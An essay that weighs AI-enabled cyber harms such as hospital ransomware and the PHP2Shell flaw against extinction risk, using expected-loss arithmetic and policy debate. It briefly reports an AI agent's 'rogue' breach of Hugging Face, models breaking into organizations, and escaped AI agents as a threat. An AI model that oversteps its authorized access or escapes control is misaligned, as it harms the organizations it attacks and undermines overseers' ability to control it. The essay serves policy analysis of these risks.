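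When a developer is deciding whether to release a capable new model, Halstead and Righetti's window of 6 to 12 months may be long enough to count the harm from misuse. But a developer can never take back published weights, so a mistaken decision to publish them could matter for much longer.

Work on today's security harms competes most directly with work on longer-term risks when a government or charity divides its safety budget, because money spent on hospital security can't also pay for research on pandemics.

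### A comparison in dollars

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose AI-assisted attacks do an extra $10 billion of damage every year, the top of GovAI's range for worms if many hackers could write elite exploits. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss from the disaster is also $10 billion a year (0.001 × $10 trillion), so by this measure the two risks are equally bad.

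| Yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss | Expected loss per year | Compared with $10 billion of yearly damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 billion | One tenth |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | Equal |
| 1% | $100 billion | Ten times |

A tenfold error in either direction would be unsurprising, because people find it very hard to tell such small chances apart.

Experience won't soon show how likely a disaster is. If the true chance is 0.1% a year, the probability of ten years without one is 99%. If it is 1%, the probability is still 90%. Someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely would need about 120 years without a disaster to favor the lower one by three to one.

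A funder also needs to know how much an extra dollar reduces each risk. Suppose $100 million could pay for a patching program that prevents 2% of the yearly damage or for research that makes the disaster 2% less likely. The patching program saves $200 million a year. The research saves the same amount on average if the yearly chance of disaster is 0.1%, but only $20 million if it is 0.01%, and $2 billion if it is 1%. The funder could count how many hospitals installed their patches, but nobody could tell whether the research had lowered the chance from 0.1% to 0.098%.

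### What the dollars leave out

The comparison leaves out deaths. If each death counts as $10 million, close to the figures US regulators use, the 42 to 67 Medicare patients killed by hospital ransomware over six years add at most $670 million. A pandemic that killed ten million people would add $100 trillion. Even a 0.01% yearly chance of that pandemic would add an expected $10 billion a year, equal to the $10 billion of yearly damage, before counting any economic loss.

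A $10 billion attack every year for a thousand years also has the same expected loss as one $10 trillion disaster in that time. Most people would prefer the smaller attacks, because companies can restore backups, insurers can pay claims, and defenders can learn from each attack before the next one. A loss of $10 trillion at once, about an eighth of what the world produced in 2017, could overwhelm the insurers and governments that normally pay for recovery, and an extinction would leave nobody to recover.

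An average also doesn't show how unevenly the harm falls. A $10 billion loss is $1.25 per person when spread over the world's population, but in practice a few firms close and a few patients die. Because dollar figures count lost income, the same attack also looks smaller in a poor country than in a rich one. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly criticizes discussion of existential risk, which it associates with wealthy groups in the global North who worry about future suffering and overlook present suffering elsewhere.

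### Present harms first

Researchers can measure how many more patients die when ransomware hits a hospital. A funder of better security in rural hospitals can check a year later whether attacks disrupted fewer of them, and stop paying if the program failed. Work on extreme risks rarely gets such feedback, so a useless program can run for years without anyone noticing. Some people also think we owe more to a person who will almost certainly be harmed than to many people who each have a tiny chance of being harmed.

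The UK House of Lords took a similar view, according to the paper on the Global Digital Compact. It concluded that apocalyptic fears about AI were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, written partly in reply, argues that the worse a failure could be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. A power company may accept a 0.1% yearly chance of losing one transformer, but it shouldn't accept the same chance of losing all of them.

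Some harms are also hard to measure only because they haven't started. In *Are large language models worth it?* (November 2025), Carlini predicted that models would soon find and exploit unknown flaws. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview less than five months later. Carlini works at Anthropic and may have known more than most people. One good prediction also doesn't make the others right. But a funder who had waited for measured damage would have started preparing too late.

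The argument for funding programs with measurable results is strongest when two programs look about equally good, because the funder will learn more from the measurable one. It is a weaker argument for giving the other program nothing.

### Extreme risks first

People who put extreme risks first point out that society can't learn from an extinction by trial and error. They can also cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In a survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction.

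Neither estimate is specific to hacking. A 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths. If better bug-finding accounts for a thousandth of that risk, its share is 400,000 expected deaths, far more than any cyberattack has caused. If it accounts for a millionth, its share is 400. No evidence shows which fraction is closer to the truth, so someone who accepts the 5% could still reasonably give hacking a low priority.

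Many people who put extreme risks first are longtermists, who think that the effects of our actions on the far future matter enormously. Extinction would end all present lives and prevent all future ones. If humanity could last for millions of years, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction seems to outweigh any present harm.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that calculations of the value of reducing existential risk often overstate the benefit by a wide margin. The first mistake is to confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over all of humanity's future. A policy that makes extinction less likely this century may do nothing about the risk in later centuries. The second is to ignore background risk, since people saved from one catastrophe may die in a different one. The third is to neglect population dynamics, for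 example by assuming that future populations will be huge when they might shrink.

The number of people who can be expected to live in the future depends heavily on the background risk of extinction. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, mentions that the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change, put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year. If that risk never changed, humanity could expect to last about another 1,000 years. With eight billion people alive at any time and lifespans of 80 years, about 100 billion people would live in that period, which is more than twelve times the present population but far from an astronomical number.

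Longtermists can answer that the risk might not stay constant. If there is a 10% chance that humanity soon makes itself almost perfectly safe and then lasts a million years, the expected future grows to about 100,000 years and ten trillion people. Thorstad's objections therefore greatly reduce the value of preventing extinction, but how much value remains depends on a guess about the distant future.

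This dispute matters less for hacking than it might seem, because protecting the eight billion people alive today already justifies a lot of effort, and the largest uncertainty is how much bug-finding changes the risk to them.

Considering irreversibility is most useful when deciding whether to release a model. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring $2 billion a year in benefits but carry a 1% chance of enabling a $1 trillion disaster. If three months of testing would reveal the danger, waiting costs $500 million and avoids an expected loss of $10 billion. If the chance of disaster is only 0.01%, waiting avoids an expected loss of just $100 million and isn't worth it. A developer can still publish after testing, so a short delay is usually a cheap precaution when the probability is very uncertain. The delay achieves less if a competitor is about to publish a similar model.

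### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Even if both kinds of risk deserve effort, dramatic warnings might draw attention away from less dramatic harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All then rated different outcomes of AI.

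The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People in every group thought those harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

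This is good evidence of how five headlines affect a reader's opinions on the same day, but it doesn't show how months of coverage affect a legislature's agenda or a funder's budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The experiments also didn't include questions about ransomware or data breaches.

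Warnings about extinction can also draw attention to present harms. Senator Josh Hawley used recent warnings about existential risk to support his investigation into the Hugging Face breach when he opened it (Kapko 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this as the normal pattern, though it acknowledges that such warnings sometimes distract from present harms.

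Warnings about existential risk may fail to move people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such campaigns haven't produced lasting public engagement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when messages describe harms closer to people's own lives, such as lost jobs and mental health problems. An advocate who cares only about extreme risks might therefore still raise more concern by talking about cyberattacks on hospitals.

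Carlini rejects for a different reason the idea that attention to longer-term risks distracts from present harms. He wants researchers who make models more capable to switch to safety, which wouldn't take people away from work on present harms. At the 2025 conference where he first gave the essay as a talk, he counted about 80% of the papers as making language models better and at most 20% as related to safety. He also argues that an expert on one kind of harm may be little use on another. Carlini reports that Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, has publicly expressed regret for writing that existential risk could "detract" from more immediate harms.

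His argument is stronger for researchers than for money, because a malware analyst can't easily become a virologist, but a foundation can quickly move a grant from malware analysis to virology.

### When the same work reduces both risks

Carlini compares AI's critics to two groups of protesters outside a coal plant. One group lives nearby and complains about soot, and the other worries about the climate. Both want the plant to burn less coal, so they have little reason to fight each other.

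A lot of security work reduces both today's harms and longer-term risks. Anthropic's models broke into real organizations through weak passwords and other basic mistakes, which criminals also exploit, so fixing those mistakes guards against both. Offline backups help a hospital recover from an attack by a ransomware gang, a state's worm or an escaped AI agent. Staff who can run a water plant by hand can keep it going no matter who attacked its computers.

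Some of this work is useful even if no attack comes. In November 2026, two US senators asked the White House for faster action against AI-enabled attacks, after a week in which computer failures had halted US air travel and disrupted banking. According to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026), the country's top homeland security official blamed the outages on aging systems, not hackers. Replacing those systems would reduce ordinary failures and leave attackers with fewer old flaws to exploit.

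The coal comparison doesn't fit disclosure, because publishing a flaw protects some people and endangers others. A week after the PHP2Shell fix, about 24 million of the 43 million PHP services that reported their version were running PHP 8.1 or older, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*. PHP's developers had no finished update for those versions, though they published source code with the fix for three of them, and some other suppliers offered their own repairs. Of the roughly 32 million services that still looked vulnerable, only about 8.8 million could be fixed by installing a finished official update. On the newest version of PHP, by contrast, nearly 75% of services already had the fix.

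Whether secrecy protects slow patchers better than publication depends on how soon attackers would find the flaw themselves. Suppose attackers can break into any machine with a flaw they know about. If defenders publish the flaw, 63% of machines stay exposed, as with PHP after two weeks. If defenders keep it secret, nobody patches, but attackers have only a 10% chance of discovering it in any month. The chance that attackers have found it passes 63% in the tenth month (1 − 0.9^10 = 65%), and until then secrecy leaves fewer machines at risk on average. If AI raises the monthly chance of discovery to 30%, the chance passes 63% in the third month.

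The calculation overstates the case for secrecy because it assumes that nobody else patches after the first two weeks. It also suggests that secrecy becomes less useful as AI improves. Two teams found the PHP flaws within weeks of each other, so the chance of someone else finding them in any given month was probably high.

Publication also did less damage than the calculation assumes, at least at first. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that mass activity began shortly after the fix came out. By October 26 one research group's decoy machines had received more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Few attempts are known to have succeeded. However, the security firm Trail of Bits had reportedly written, but not published, an exploit that worked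 on standard configurations. If somebody published such an exploit, owners who couldn't patch would be in much more danger.

Finding flaws faster than people can fix them can also overload maintainers and leave a growing list of known, unfixed flaws that would be valuable to steal. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, said in remarks that Willison quotes that AI-written reports went from obvious junk to real flaws within about a month. Daniel Stenberg of curl was spending hours a day on such reports. A company that finds flaws should therefore pay for fixes as well as searches, and may sometimes do more good by pausing the search until maintainers catch up.

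Cyber work can also crowd out other safety work. Patching servers doesn't protect against pathogens, and a government's few experts on advanced AI can't study biological risk while they are building hacking tests. This is hard to avoid when cyber incidents are in the news every week, because officials will want to respond to those first.

Carlini names another case where the two groups might come to disagree. Some people who fear extinction would like every computer chip to report its calculations to a government, so that nobody could secretly train a dangerous model. That would be reasonable if the danger were real and near, but otherwise people would give up a lot of privacy for nothing. Carlini thinks society is still so far from taking sensible precautions that most of them help both groups. He is probably right about cheap measures such as patching and backups. As precautions become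 more expensive or intrusive, people's estimates of the extreme risk matter more, and the two groups are likely to disagree.

### Can smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that ordinary attacks can lead to extreme disasters. In what she calls an "accumulative" risk, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes permanent collapse. She contrasts this with a "decisive" risk, in which a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI taking over, would cause extinction or permanent collapse.

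In her example, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals routinely break into household devices. AI-driven cyberattacks then black out power grids on three continents, and markets crash. People no longer believe official information, so governments can't organize a recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

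Civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh responds that today's world is much more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that societies can't recover from them. Her scenario also depends on more than small harms, because it includes simultaneous cyberattacks on power grids on three continents. No grid cyberattack has come close to causing even the week-long American blackout that GovAI studied, and simultaneous attacks would be harder still. Such attacks would put even a previously healthy world in serious trouble.

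A less extreme version of her argument is more convincing, because emergencies can overlap. Suppose that serious cyber emergencies start at random, four times a year, and that each takes a month of hard work to contain. The chance that two or more are under way at any given moment is about 4%. With twelve a year, the chance is about 26%, so tripling the number of emergencies makes overlaps about six times as common. If overlapping emergencies do more damage than separate ones because the same experts have to handle both, adding up the damage each incident would do on its own understates the total.

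Some experts worry more about slow harms than sudden ones. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk is that it comes from rogue AI rather than from structural harms that accumulate. That is one person's view, but it shows that the same reasoning can lead someone to worry about both present harms and catastrophe.

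Kasirzadeh proposes that regulators in different sectors watch for growing strain and share what they learn, while a central body oversees the most advanced AI. For example, a banking regulator and an energy regulator might each see a few minor break-ins and discover only by sharing reports that all of them came through the same software supplier. Another objection is that nobody can predict how so many harms will interact. She replies that this complexity is a reason to monitor them. Regulators would still need to know how much strain is too much, and she leaves setting those thresholds to other work.

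### Do smaller disasters lead to reform?

A smaller disaster might also reduce the risk of a larger one by frightening people into acting. Microsoft made changes after the worms of the early 2000s, for example, and large worms then became rare. But Microsoft controlled the software, so it could improve security for millions of users without persuading each of them. After PHP2Shell, millions of separate owners had to act, and many didn't.

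The Hugging Face breach drew a quick political response but has led to little law so far. By July 24, two members of Congress from different parties had proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would make leading developers build a way to shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). A Senate hearing on September 30 ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Senator Hawley wanted developers to be liable for harm their agents cause, while the White House preferred voluntary commitments.

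*Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face's CEO Says We Doesn't Need* (Bolt, 2026) reported that, unlike Hawley, the chief executive of the attacked company thought existing cyber laws were probably sufficient. People can agree after a disaster that something went wrong and still disagree about what to change. In December, the Associated Press still expected new AI laws to face a difficult path, even though Democrats were about to take control of Congress. OpenAI made internal changes faster because they didn't require a vote.

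Suppose a $10 billion attack leads to reforms that, for ten years, halve a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss. The reforms reduce expected losses by $50 billion, five times what the attack cost. If the yearly chance were only 0.01%, they would reduce expected losses by $5 billion, half what the attack cost. Even in the first case, nobody should welcome the attack, because governments could adopt the same reforms without it.

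Reforms made after an incident may also address the wrong problem. A company that has just had a leak from a test network will probably secure its test networks, which may not help against the next failure. People can also stop responding to repeated warnings, especially if each emergency turns out milder than feared, as PHP2Shell did.

Carlini recommends writing down in advance what you would do if a particular danger appeared. For example, he might support publishing models' weights as long as the models can't easily help someone make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. A legislature could likewise decide now that if an AI agent breaks into another company, the agent's developer must let in outside investigators within a week, so that the response wouldn't depend on how frightened people were at the time.
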